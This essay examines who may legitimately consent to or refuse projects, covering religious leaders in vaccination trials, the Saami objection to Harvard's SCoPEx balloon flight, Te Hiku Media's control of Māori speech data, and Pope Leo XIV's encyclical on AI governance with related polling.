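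Surveys that tested clergy as messengers have produced contradictory results. Viskupič and Wiltse, in *The Messenger Matters*, showed 709 unvaccinated voters in South Dakota identical messages from a political, religious or medical leader, and concluded that religious leaders could help overcome hesitancy. An experiment in five countries during the pandemic found that religious endorsements had little effect in four of them, but reduced hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines by 7.4 percentage points in Kazakhstan.

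In March 2025, Karpa, Pisareva and colleagues returned to Kazakhstan and asked 1,420 parents about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (*Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent*, 2026). Among parents who read no endorsement, 76% said they would vaccinate their children or already had. The figure was 6.6 points lower among those who read that the Grand Mufti, the country's highest Muslim authority, had called the vaccine safe and halal. An endorsement from the president or the chief sanitary doctor lowered it by about as much. Muslims hardly reacted to any of the three endorsements, while support among non-Muslims fell by 11 or 12 points.

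Karpa and colleagues suggest that compulsory vaccination during the pandemic had left people resentful of authorities in general. There is reason to be cautious about the size of this backlash, however, because no endorsement made a detectable difference among the 529 parents whose children were not yet vaccinated. The fall seems to have come mainly from parents who had already vaccinated their children but still answered "no" after reading the endorsement. Their answers could not change whether their children were vaccinated, so they may have been expressing irritation. Religious permission was probably irrelevant in any case, since only two of the 829 people who wrote about their experience of vaccination gave religion as a reason for refusing it.

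Religious endorsement did not help in Somalia either. Aarslew, Haas and Khadka (2023), in *Despite misinformation, low trust, and conflict in Somalia, high demand for vaccines*, found that 95% of people who saw no endorsement agreed that everyone should get vaccinated against COVID-19, so an endorsement could hardly have raised support. Agreement was about 8 percentage points lower when the statement came from clan elders and religious leaders. The effect was not statistically significant on the full four-point scale of agreement, and an earlier round of the survey had found no effect.

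Field trials are more informative because they measure what people did. For *The Power of Faith* (2025), Avdeenko, Gärtner and colleagues randomly divided 886 villages in rural Pakistan into three groups in late 2020. The first group received no message, the second received phone calls with advice about COVID-19, and the third received the calls while local imams also endorsed the advice over mosque loudspeakers. Two months later, the calls alone had made no detectable difference. In the villages where imams endorsed the advice, people were 4.2 percentage points less likely to have worked outside the home in the past week, a relative fall of 11%, and men saw fewer people socially. Mask-wearing and handwashing did not change. Hearing the advice twice may account for part of the effect, though Avdeenko and colleagues found no sign that more announcements had more influence.

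*Effects of engaging communities in decision-making and action* (Oyo-Ita, Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues, 2021) reports another trial, in Cross River, a mostly Christian state in southern Nigeria. The researchers trained village heads and religious leaders in four districts to promote childhood vaccination, and compared them with four where they trained nobody. They surveyed about 2,500 children under two at the start and again two years later.

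| Children's vaccinations | Untrained districts, start | Untrained districts, end | Trained districts, start | Trained districts, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Some | 42% | 35% | 48% | 48% |
| Up to date | 48% | 55% | 46% | 52% |

By the end, almost every child in the trained districts had received at least one vaccine. But the share who were up to date, the trial's main measure, rose no faster there than elsewhere. Most clinics offered vaccinations only once a month, and pastors could encourage mothers to go but could not make vaccinations available more often. The trial also trained health workers, so the first result may not be due to the religious leaders alone.

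These findings are more mixed than what organisers of such programmes usually report. *Public health partnerships with faith-based organizations to support vaccination uptake*, a review of 167 initiatives, found that 119 reported success, mostly based on interviews, media reports and case studies. Only five of the initiatives with positive figures had run a randomised trial. People who have spent a year working with churches are likely to believe that it helped, and those whose project failed are less likely to write it up.

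### Promoting a decision and sharing in it

In nearly all of these studies, religious leaders promoted a decision that others had made, which is ethically different from having a part in making it. One way to distinguish the two is to consider what would have happened if a leader had objected. If an imam in the Pakistani trial had said that labourers could not afford to stay at home, he could have kept his loudspeaker off, but the advice would have stayed the same. When Kano's leaders objected, they changed who watched the tests and who supplied the vaccine. The trial in Cross River fell in between. It gave leaders some influence by reviving nine dormant local committees that oversee clinics, but its purpose was to get more children to follow a vaccination schedule that was already fixed.

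There is nothing wrong with a religious leader promoting vaccination if the leader believes the message and is free to refuse. Njeru (2026), writing for the vaccine alliance Gavi, describes a sheikh in Nairobi who counsels worried parents and bases his support for vaccines on *hifz al-nafs*, the Islamic principle of preserving life. A legitimate government does not have to reopen its decision on measles vaccination in every mosque, and it may not have time to during an outbreak.

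Promotion goes wrong when officials use it instead of listening to objections. They choose promoters who already agree with the plan, so they are unlikely to learn from them what is wrong with it. Datti Ahmed was mistaken about the vaccine's contents, but he also asked why donors who cared about Nigerian children did not do more about deadlier diseases. Sermons could not answer that question. Nigeria's polio teams responded better from 2006, when they began to bring other vaccines and health supplies, such as bed nets. Sermons may persuade people to accept a policy, or an AI model that a company has already released, without making it any more legitimate in the normative sense.

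Leaders' role should depend on the question. Only a laboratory can establish whether a vaccine contains oestrogen, though communities can reasonably ask for a laboratory they trust. Communities have a stronger claim to a say in which diseases should take priority and who may run experiments on their children. Jegede proposes an ethics committee in every Nigerian local government area, made up partly of trained community volunteers. Each committee would have the power to reject health research, and so could have stopped Pfizer's trial.

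People can share in a decision without having a veto, though. Shekarau's government was willing to sacrifice a few of Kano's children to polio, and neither those children nor families abroad had any say in that choice. Vaccine from Indonesia had helped to end the boycott, and in 2005 the Nigerian virus reached that country.

Using religious messengers may also change whom people trust. Adil Ahsan, a doctoral student at Harvard, ran a pilot study in Lahore in which either imams or health workers taught couples about handwashing. Ahsan told the Mittal Institute (2026) that people who heard the advice from an imam were more likely to prefer imams for medical information afterwards, even on matters unrelated to religion. A full trial with hundreds of imams and health workers was due to start in the summer of 2026. If the trial confirms this result, health ministries that use imams as messengers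 will also increase people's trust in imams on medical questions, which is a risk if those imams disagree with doctors.

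## Indigenous consent: a Saami objection in Sweden and Māori control of speech data

Jegede's proposed ethics committees would let Nigerian communities refuse research on their children. Indigenous peoples already have a similar claim in international law, called free, prior and informed consent. It requires governments to ask Indigenous peoples before approving projects that affect them. Consent is "free" if nobody has bullied or bribed them into agreeing, "prior" if they hear about the project while it can still change, and "informed" if they understand what it involves and what could go wrong. They decide collectively, through their own institutions, and may refuse or attach conditions.

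The standard comes mainly from the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, partly because they feared that consent would amount to a veto, but all four have since endorsed it. Several articles mention consent, and the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2018) has studied them. Under Article 32, states must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before approving any project that affects their lands. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions.

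The declaration does not bind governments as a treaty would. An International Labour Organization convention does, but only in countries that have ratified it, and Sweden has not. The Arctic Institute's *Sámi Council Resistance to SCoPEX Highlights the Complex Questions Surrounding Geoengineering* (2021) points out that there is also no universal standard for putting consent into practice, and officials often treat consent as a formality they can meet by sharing some information.

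### A balloon flight from Kiruna

The dispute in Sweden was over solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. One method is to spread tiny particles in the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have cooled the Earth in the same way. This would not remove carbon dioxide, so temperatures could rise quickly if the spraying suddenly stopped. Most research on the method relies on computer models. Frank Keutsch and David Keith of Harvard designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to check how particles behave in the stratosphere itself.

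They planned a first flight for June 2021 from Esrange, a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden. Kiruna is in Sápmi, the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, some of whom herd reindeer. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard research team, said the balloon would test a new platform's winch, propellers, power supply, navigation and communications. It would carry no particles or equipment for releasing them. Operators launched more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019, so the flight itself would have been fairly routine.

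If it went well, later flights would release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk (SRM360, *Outdoor Experiments*). Keutsch estimates that a Boeing 747 emits as much in less than a minute (Dunleavy 2021, *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*).

The two sides disagree about why the team had come to Sweden. Keutsch's group cites the pandemic and an American balloon company's loss of access to launch services. The Saami Council's petition, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down*, attributes the move to protests by Indigenous peoples in the United States. Nobody consulted the Saami. The Saami Council, a federation of nine Saami organisations from the four countries, heard about the flight in February 2021 from the Indigenous Environmental Network, an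 American group that campaigns against geoengineering.

On 24 February the Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee that Harvard had set up to oversee SCoPEx. Their letter, the Saami Council's *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), objected that the team had arranged a flight without talking to Sweden's government, its researchers or the Saami, and that Harvard had chosen a committee made up almost entirely of Americans. They also objected to the technology itself, which might disrupt weather that billions of people depend on for food and water, and might tempt governments to put off cutting emissions. They saw "no acceptable reasons" for conducting SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else, and wanted research to stop until there was "full, global consensus".

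They also objected to a comment by the SCoPEx team on the committee's draft plan for public engagement. The team had argued that no single research project should have to answer whether solar geoengineering is ethical, who should decide on it, or whether research leads to use, because such a requirement would halt research. The signatories replied that the risks were so unusual that these questions had to come first.

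On 31 March the committee advised Harvard to suspend the flight, saying it needed to hear from people in Sweden before it could make a recommendation. Dunleavy reports that, until then, the team and committee had planned to invite public views only once flights began to release particles. The committee promised a "listening-based engagement activity" to help it understand Swedish and Indigenous perspectives, according to The Harvard Crimson. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which runs Esrange, called off the flight the same day, noting that scientists were divided over geoengineering (AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021)).

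The promised engagement never happened. The committee approached the Council, but the Council thought the invitation was about future flights in Sweden and wanted to discuss whether geoengineering made sense at all. In June it joined more than 30 other Indigenous organisations in asking Harvard to close the project. The team suspended its work in August 2023, and in March 2024 Shaw and Stock announced on Harvard's behalf, in *An Update on SCoPEx*, that Keutsch had given up the project. Keutsch told E&E News, an American energy and environment news service, that it was time for other avenues of research (*High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, reprinted in Scientific American). The Saami objection clearly helped to stop the flight in 2021. Its influence on the end of the project three years later is less clear, though Keith had said in between that "if it is Harvard against indigenous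 peoples, we can't proceed".

### A harmless test or a first step?

Critics of the Saami Council can point out that the flight would not have hurt anyone, and the Council's vice-president, Åsa Larsson Blind, largely agrees. Asked about local environmental effects in C2G's *An interview with Åsa Larsson Blind, Vice-President of the Saami Council* (2022), she replied, "That was not the reason." Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution, told Dunleavy that stopping experiments that are benign in themselves sets "a very dangerous precedent". In his worst case, a government resorts to geoengineering in an emergency without understanding its effects. Research could prevent that, or show that the method doesn't work.

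Stopping careful researchers may also leave the field to careless ones, as the economist Gernot Wagner argues in Temple's *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and the Mexican government then said it would prohibit geoengineering. The start-up might well have done this whatever happened to SCoPEx. There is better evidence that stopping research can make researchers less open. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, quotes one of SCoPEx's lead investigators as saying, "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way".

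Defenders of the Council answer that it objected to what the balloon flight would lead to, not to the balloon itself. They argue that people who would be affected by a project are entitled to question it even if its first step is harmless. The Kiruna flight was meant only to make later flights possible, and those were meant only to study a technology that would affect everyone. There is also a practical reason to object early. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), Indigenous peoples have learned that stopping a project early is often their only chance, because developers later point to the money they have already spent.

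The defenders are right about procedure. Harvard created its committee only after SCoPEx had been under way for several years, and Talati (2024) adds in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* that the university had intended the committee for an experiment in the United States. Bedsworth admits that it looked to outsiders like an afterthought, or even a way to justify the project. Keutsch told Dunleavy he had thought it pretentious to approach scientists around the world before he knew whether the equipment worked. His worry is understandable, but the delay meant that people in Sápmi learned about the flight from a campaign group.

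The Council's demand to end the research is harder to defend as a matter of right. Article 32 protects a people's lands, and the Council wasn't claiming that the flight would damage any. When C2G's interviewer asked whether local people have a greater right to refuse an experiment with global consequences, Larsson Blind did not claim one. She said the Saami had spoken up because they "would also be affected". Farmers in Niger and Bangladesh would be affected too, and nobody asked them either. Some of them might want to know whether the technology could protect them from extreme heat. Requiring full global consensus would give a veto to each of them and to every oil-exporting government.

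*Dimming the midnight sun?* argues that Harvard's failure to consult the Saami Council drove the Council into an alliance with campaigners. But Larsson Blind has said that the Council reacted "quite instinctively" to the idea of solar geoengineering itself, so it might have refused even if Harvard had asked first. In Australia, by contrast, researchers who sprayed seawater near the Great Barrier Reef to brighten clouds first got the consent of the traditional owners, the Manduburra, who sent an observer and welcomed the work. The Manduburra wanted to save the reef, and liked that the technique used no chemicals. The Saami Council's June letter, *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project* (2021), rejects solar geoengineering "in any ecosystems anywhere", which would seem to rule out an experiment that another Indigenous people had approved.

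### How similar is AI research?

Much AI research also consists of steps that are harmless in themselves. Training a slightly larger model may hurt nobody, so an outsider who objected would struggle to name a victim. But some developers say they are working towards systems that would change everyone's life. If researchers can run each experiment without answering whether anyone should build such systems, and no other forum takes up the question, companies will settle it by carrying on. AI companies can also choose their own outside advisers, as Harvard did, and can do so after setting their goals.

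The Council's argument is stronger when applied to AI, because AI moves from research to use so quickly. A company can turn an experimental model into a product within months, whereas cooling the planet would require flying aircraft for decades, and every government would see them.

On the other hand, SCoPEx needed a launch site, and Harvard had no customers waiting for the results. A community can refuse a data centre on its land, but the company can build it elsewhere, and the refusal does not change what the model does. Critics of AI should also be careful about which experiments they try to stop. Keutsch wanted to learn how the particles behave, including whether they would do damage. The nearest AI equivalent may be a test of whether a model deceives its operators, and even supporters of a ban on superintelligence would have good reason to allow that test.

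### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, decided to build its own AI to help transcribe its recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language. The broadcaster is a charity that belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes (RNZ, 2024). Its archive contains about 1,000 hours of speech, recorded over more than 30 years. Only about 4% of New Zealanders can hold a conversation in te reo Māori, so recordings of native speakers are valuable to learners.

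Speech recognisers learn from recordings paired with the correct text, and very few of these existed for Māori. Te Hiku asked people to read phrases aloud through a website. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that they recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. About 2,500 people took part, probably because they knew the station and what it wanted the recordings for. Te Hiku then used DeepSpeech, free software from the American non-profit Mozilla, to build the first speech recogniser for Māori, which was about 86% accurate.

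A later version is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). If these figures measure accuracy by word, the model gets about one word in twelve wrong in Māori and nearly one in five in mixed speech. Te Hiku built it with a toolkit from the American chipmaker Nvidia (Lee, in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*). Te Hiku controls its data but relies on foreign companies for some of the technology.

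Outside firms wanted the recordings. The American company Lionbridge offered to pay for Māori speech by the hour, but Te Hiku refused. Well into the twentieth century, New Zealand's schools had punished children for speaking Māori, and Te Hiku's leaders did not want foreign companies to profit from selling the language back to those children's descendants. The volunteers had also agreed to be recorded to help the language, not to help a company build products.

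Te Hiku Media wrote its own licence, based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian looks after something for other people, including those not yet born, and so, unlike an owner, is not free to sell it. One version, the *Kaitiakitanga License*, covers recordings that people submit to Te Hiku's transcription service. They remain guardians of what they submit, and may share it to improve the service only as *tikanga*, or Māori custom, allows. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku also forbids anyone to use its tools for discrimination or surveillance. In 2024, RNZ gave Te Hiku access to old RNZ broadcasts under similar conditions. Nobody could profit from the access or reuse the recordings beyond what had been agreed, and the tools would be checked for how well they handled dialects and names that people no longer use.

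Supporters of open data may find this one-sided, since Te Hiku built its first recogniser on software that Mozilla's programmers gave away. A Māori student with a good idea has to ask for permission too. Te Hiku answers that open data mostly benefits whoever has the most computing power, and few Māori have much. Mozilla's programmers also chose to share their work, whereas an elder who spoke on the radio in 1995 could not have agreed to let the recording be used to train an AI model.

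The licence binds only people who get the data from Te Hiku. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. OpenAI counted nearly 1,400 hours of Māori in that audio, more than Te Hiku's whole archive. The true amount may be smaller, because software identified the languages, and OpenAI found that most of the audio labelled as Welsh was English. Te Hiku's staff asked where the Māori audio had come from and who had given OpenAI the right to use it, and called the project another case of colonisation.

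Someone who posts a grandfather's speech online for relatives to hear has not agreed to let a company train a model on it. Mistakes also matter more in a language with few fluent speakers, because learners who pick up an error from a machine may never meet anyone who corrects it. OpenAI's defenders can say that people had put the audio online for anyone to hear, and that Whisper was free for everyone, including Māori teachers. OpenAI could not have traced every speaker, but it could have approached Māori broadcasters before it started.

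Te Hiku's work has since grown into Papa Reo, a seven-year project to help smaller Indigenous communities build language tools while keeping control of their data. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* notes that New Zealand's government funds the project and that it is the only one of its kind not led by a university. Te Hiku won the grant in 2019, so the seven years are nearly over.

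Other Māori developers are using the idea of guardianship. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has a model that speaks Māori in the voice of a woman named Katipa. Telkom University reports that Keegan does not plan to release it publicly and is discussing guardianship with Katipa's three iwi. A Wellington company has donated the computing power to run it, but only for a year.

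### Who can refuse, and what can they refuse?

The Saami Council has spoken for Saami interests since 1956, but Saami voters do not elect it. They elect their own parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland, which work with the Council at the United Nations. The Barents Observer's *They see us as a problem rather than partners* reports that herding villages near Esrange fear that more satellite launches will harm their reindeer, and that one village, Saarivuoma, opposes landing platforms for rocket tests on its land. The villages' objections are much more typical consent claims than the Council's objection to the balloon.

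Even an elected body's consent may not settle whether a people has agreed. In 2012 a company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off Haida Gwaii, in western Canada, to feed plankton that would absorb carbon dioxide. One of the islands' two Haida band councils had consented, but the other had not, and many Haida people said the council that agreed did not represent them.

Māori speech raises the same problem in a milder form. Te Hiku belongs to five iwi, but dozens of other iwi share the language. A Māori mother who wants a phone that understands her children might wish that Te Hiku had sold the data. It is also unclear whether an individual or a group should decide. The Spinoff reports that people who contribute recordings to Te Hiku keep ownership of them. But in the same article Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, calls individual ownership of data a very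 *Pākehā* (European New Zealander) idea, because knowledge about a family or tribe belongs to all of it. If a speaker wanted to sell a recording and her relatives objected, she could sell it under individual ownership but not under collective ownership.

James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, sensibly argued in 2009 that the declaration gives Indigenous peoples no general veto, but that the more directly and seriously a project affects them, the stronger the presumption that it should not go ahead without their consent. By that test, the Saami had a strong claim to be heard about the Kiruna flight but a weak claim to stop it. Te Hiku's claim over its recordings is much stronger, because they contain the voices of its own people. Its refusal also restricts others less, since Lionbridge remained free to ask other Māori speakers.

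In practice, Indigenous peoples have often had the least power where their claim was strongest. In October 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licences for two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula violated the rights of Saami reindeer herders, but the turbines kept running, and the herders eventually accepted settlements that left the turbines in place. Amnesty International's *Just transition or ‘green colonialism’?* describes mines and energy projects across Sweden, Norway and Finland that threaten Saami livelihoods without the people's consent. The owners of the Fosen wind farms had already built them and were selling the electricity, whereas Harvard only had to call off a balloon flight. AI companies with data centres to pay for and customers to keep are in much the same position as the Fosen owners.

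## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

Pope Leo XIV argues in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), that the ability to build powerful AI gives nobody the right to decide what it does to everyone else. The Vatican published the encyclical in May 2026. His claim is much broader than the Saami Council's objection to one balloon flight or Te Hiku Media's effort to protect one archive.

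New Lines Magazine's *The Surprising Reach of Pope Leo’s New Doctrine on AI* (2026) describes an encyclical as essentially a papal letter issued as guidance. It is among the most authoritative documents a pope writes. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members and expects them to take its moral teaching seriously, but they have more freedom to disagree with a pope's judgements about a particular technology or law than with the moral principles he teaches.

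### From the Rome Call to *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Vatican had been working with technology companies for years. In February 2020 its Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short pledge whose first signatories included Microsoft, IBM and the Italian government. Signatories promise to follow six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions in 2024. The pledge is voluntary and nobody enforces it. A company can sign it without giving any outsider power over its products, so it adds little to the input legitimacy of the company's decisions.

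In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence. They argued that intelligence in the fullest sense involves conscience and openness to truth, and that no algorithm can replace human discernment. They also warned against autonomous weapons and wanted decisions about regulating AI spread across several levels of society. The encyclical's main political idea was therefore not new, but Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* points out that an encyclical has much more authority than a departmental note.

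Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII had defended the rights of industrial workers. Soon after his election, Leo XIV told cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of that encyclical, as AI was bringing another industrial revolution. Transformative AI is also defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Hatch (2026) notes in *A Baptist reading of Pope Leo’s Magnifica Humanitas* that the subject of a pope's first encyclical often indicates his later priorities.

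Leo presented the encyclical himself on 25 May. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah attended, and the company has also consulted religious leaders about its models.

### Companies as the highest level of power

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the level closest to the people affected, and that higher levels should support them. Pope Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in 1931, the year Mussolini's government shut down Catholic youth groups. Pius held that it is unjust for a larger body to take over what a smaller one can do for itself. For example, a city should leave a nursery to the parents if they run it well, but help them repair the roof if it falls in.

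Catholic writers usually treat the state as the higher level, and count businesses among the smaller bodies that it should not absorb. In paragraphs 68 to 72 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo instead treats technology companies as the highest level of power. He includes religious institutions among the bodies that ought to have a voice.

Leo applies this to alignment, which means making an AI system act on intended goals or values. In paragraph 107 he objects to leaving alignment to a few people. Many researchers treat it as a technical problem, but a technical solution would not meet his objection. Even if a company's model did exactly what its makers intended, they would still have chosen its values. Leo adds in paragraph 108 that communities must be more than "passive recipients" of AI.

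In paragraph 110, Leo calls for "disarming" AI, by which he means denying that technical power confers a right to govern. But New Lines Magazine quotes him calling AI "a valuable tool" and asking for a "measured and vigilant approach" to it.

### The argument without the theology

These passages add up to an argument about legitimacy in the normative sense, which runs roughly like this:

- Decisions that shape people's lives belong at the lowest level that can make them well.
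- A few companies now make such decisions about AI for nearly everyone.
- Their technical power gives them no right to do so.
- Their decisions are therefore not rightful unless the communities affected have a real part in them.

God does not appear in any of these steps. Leo believes that people have dignity because God created them, but an atheist who thinks they have it for some other reason can reach his conclusion by the same steps. The easiest step to accept is that power does not confer a right, just as being able to open every door in town does not give a locksmith the right to decide who lives where.

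Subsidiarity has secular supporters too. The European Union's treaties contain a version of it, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that farmers and fishers often manage shared water or fish stocks well without distant officials. By Rawls's standard, a legislator could offer Leo's argument as a public reason.

A secular reader may hold subsidiarity less firmly than Leo does, though. If it is only a rule of thumb, based on local people usually knowing their own situation best, evidence can overturn it. Suppose twenty engineers write a set of values for a model, and the model turns out kinder and better informed than any a worldwide consultation could produce. On Joseph Raz's account of authority, the engineers might be entitled to decide, because people would act better by following them. Leo could still object, because Catholic teaching treats taking part in decisions as part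 of a good human life. Someone who doesn't share that view needs another reason to care about participation when the results are good, such as Locke's requirement of consent.

Defenders of AI companies can answer that nobody has to use a chatbot and that a government can order a company to withdraw one. A government could hardly do that if companies were the highest level of power, as Leo describes them. His description is most accurate where no law yet protects people, as when a clerk loses her job to an AI model and no government is willing to act for her.

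Even if Leo is right about the companies, subsidiarity gives religious communities less authority over AI than some campaigners want. It favours the lowest level that can make a decision well, and for some decisions about AI that level is very high. A parish can decide whether its school should use an AI tutor, but it cannot test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If every diocese or country could set its own limit on dangerous models, the loosest limit could put everyone else at risk.

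| Decision | Lowest level likely to make it well | What a religious community could do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a parish school uses an AI tutor | The school and its parents | Decide |
| How a chatbot explains a religion's teaching | The company, with advice from members of that religion | Correct mistakes and object |
| Whether companies may sell AI companions to children | National or state legislatures | Give evidence and campaign |
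| Whether anyone may build superintelligence | Governments acting together | Try to persuade governments |

Each of these rows is debatable, but together they are a problem for the representation argument. Communities have the strongest claim to decide an issue when it mostly affects them. On superintelligence, which worries campaigners most, subsidiarity favours deciding by treaty, where a bishop would be one voice among very many.

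Another difficulty with Leo's objection to alignment by a few is that somebody has to choose a model's values. A company that leaves a question to its training data is still choosing, because it accepts whatever the internet happened to contain. Wider participation would not produce one set of values either. A Catholic hospital and a Dutch clinic that lawfully practises euthanasia would want different answers from a medical model. A partial solution, based on subsidiarity, is for public authorities to set a few firm limits and for communities to adjust the model within them. The company would then lose some control over the model's values, but the hospital's managers would gain it, and nurses and patients who disagreed with them might be no better off.

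Critics can also use subsidiarity against the Church. Pius XII said in 1946 that the principle applied to the Church, subject to its hierarchy, yet popes appoint most bishops, and ordinary Catholics vote for neither popes nor bishops. This weakens a bishop's claim to bring the views of local Catholics to AI companies, though it doesn't give the companies any better right to govern. The claim is especially weak on subjects such as IVF, where most local Catholics ignore the Vatican.

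Leo's phrase "passive recipients" is useful for judging consultations. A company that asks clergy to explain its finished model to their congregations is still treating those congregations as passive recipients, much as in the Pakistani trial, where imams broadcast advice that others had written.

### Reactions in Congress, industry and philosophy

American Jesuits followed the encyclical with a letter to Congress. Catholic policy experts said the encyclical was already shaping conversations about AI in Congress, and they thought it could help bring about rules on children's online safety and protections for workers (Flores, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*). Both causes had plenty of support before Leo wrote about AI, so it will be hard to tell how much he contributed if Congress acts on them.

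The technology industry responded politely, and sometimes enthusiastically. McLellan's *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (2026) reports that both men had endorsed it by August. A Catholic technology executive urged AI companies to use the encyclical as a practical guide, according to The Catholic Herald's *Tech leaders should take Pope Leo XIV’s AI encyclical seriously*. The theologian Anna Rowlands discussed the industry's response on a podcast. The accompanying article, America Magazine's *Why Pope Leo’s A.I. encyclical is resonating with tech leaders* (2026), describes the encyclical as viral.

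These accounts come from Catholic publications, whose editors have reason to look for signs of the pope's influence. An executive can also praise the encyclical and agree that AI should serve human dignity without changing anything at the company. It would be much more surprising if a chief executive accepted paragraph 110 and gave people outside the company the power to stop a release.

Leo denies in the encyclical that AI systems have any experience, writing that they "do not feel joy or pain" and do not mature through relationships. Advocates of moral concern for AI, who might otherwise sympathise with his politics, object that nobody understands consciousness well enough to be so sure. In 2024, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and several colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future and that companies should prepare for it.

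Leo has good reasons to doubt that machines have feelings. A chatbot that calls itself lonely has learned from the writing of lonely people, so its testimony is weak evidence. Companies may also profit when customers believe that a product loves them. But Leo goes further and rules out machine feelings altogether. Someone who believes that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness will not think a body is necessary, and engineers are giving AI systems bodies anyway. Hochschild (2026), in *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment*, agrees with Leo's conclusion but thinks the encyclical raises questions about the nature of consciousness that Catholics can no longer avoid.

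The dispute also matters for legitimacy. If those affected by a decision should have a part in it, a machine that could suffer would seem to have some claim to be considered, or at least to have a person speak for it. Leo can avoid this conclusion only if he is right that machines don't have experiences, or if he has another reason to limit participation to humans.

### Did the encyclical change opinion?

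Americans agree with some of what Leo wrote. *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports a poll of 1,604 adult citizens that YouGov ran with The Economist from 29 May to 1 June, just after the encyclical came out. In the poll, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Asked about two shortened statements from Leo, 83% agreed that AI does not feel joy or pain or know from within what love and friendship mean, and 61% agreed that we can embrace AI for relieving suffering as long as we keep our "capacity for relationship and love".

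YouGov did not tell respondents that the statements were Pope Leo's. The full questionnaire, published by YouGov (2026), mentions him only in an earlier list of public figures, where 55% viewed him favourably and 23% unfavourably. Respondents who liked him and those who disliked him agreed with his statements at similar rates. Some reporters nevertheless took the results as support for the pope. Scanlon, in *Poll*, wrote that 61% "agreed with Pope Leo", and quoted a longer version of the sentence about joy and pain than respondents had seen.

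Because the statements were shown without attribution, the poll is decent evidence that Leo's ideas appeal to people who have little regard for him. It does not show that he persuaded anyone, because nobody had put the same two statements to a comparable sample before the encyclical, and YouGov did not ask, in its published questions on AI, whether people had heard of the encyclical. Most of the 83% may have held that view of machines for years. People also tend to agree with statements that sound pleasant. In the same poll, 65% agreed with a forecast by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will let people do things in ways nobody has yet thought of, slightly more than agreed with the pope's hopeful statement.

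Putting Leo's name on the statements would not have solved the problem. A devout Catholic might agree out of loyalty and someone angry with the pope might disagree out of spite, so the answers would partly reflect what people thought of him rather than the idea. A single poll would also still have no earlier result to compare with.

The question about speed does have earlier results. In YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), from two weeks before the encyclical's publication, 71% thought AI was moving too fast. The lower figure in the later poll may not mean that the encyclical calmed people down, because 12% chose "don't know" in that poll, and YouGov apparently didn't offer that option in the earlier one, where the answers add up to 100%. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)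 provides a third result, from February.

| Survey, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |

If we exclude respondents who were unsure, the three results are within a few points of each other, and the fall after the encyclical becomes a rise of 3 points. The last poll alone has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so neither the fall nor the rise is strong evidence that opinion changed.

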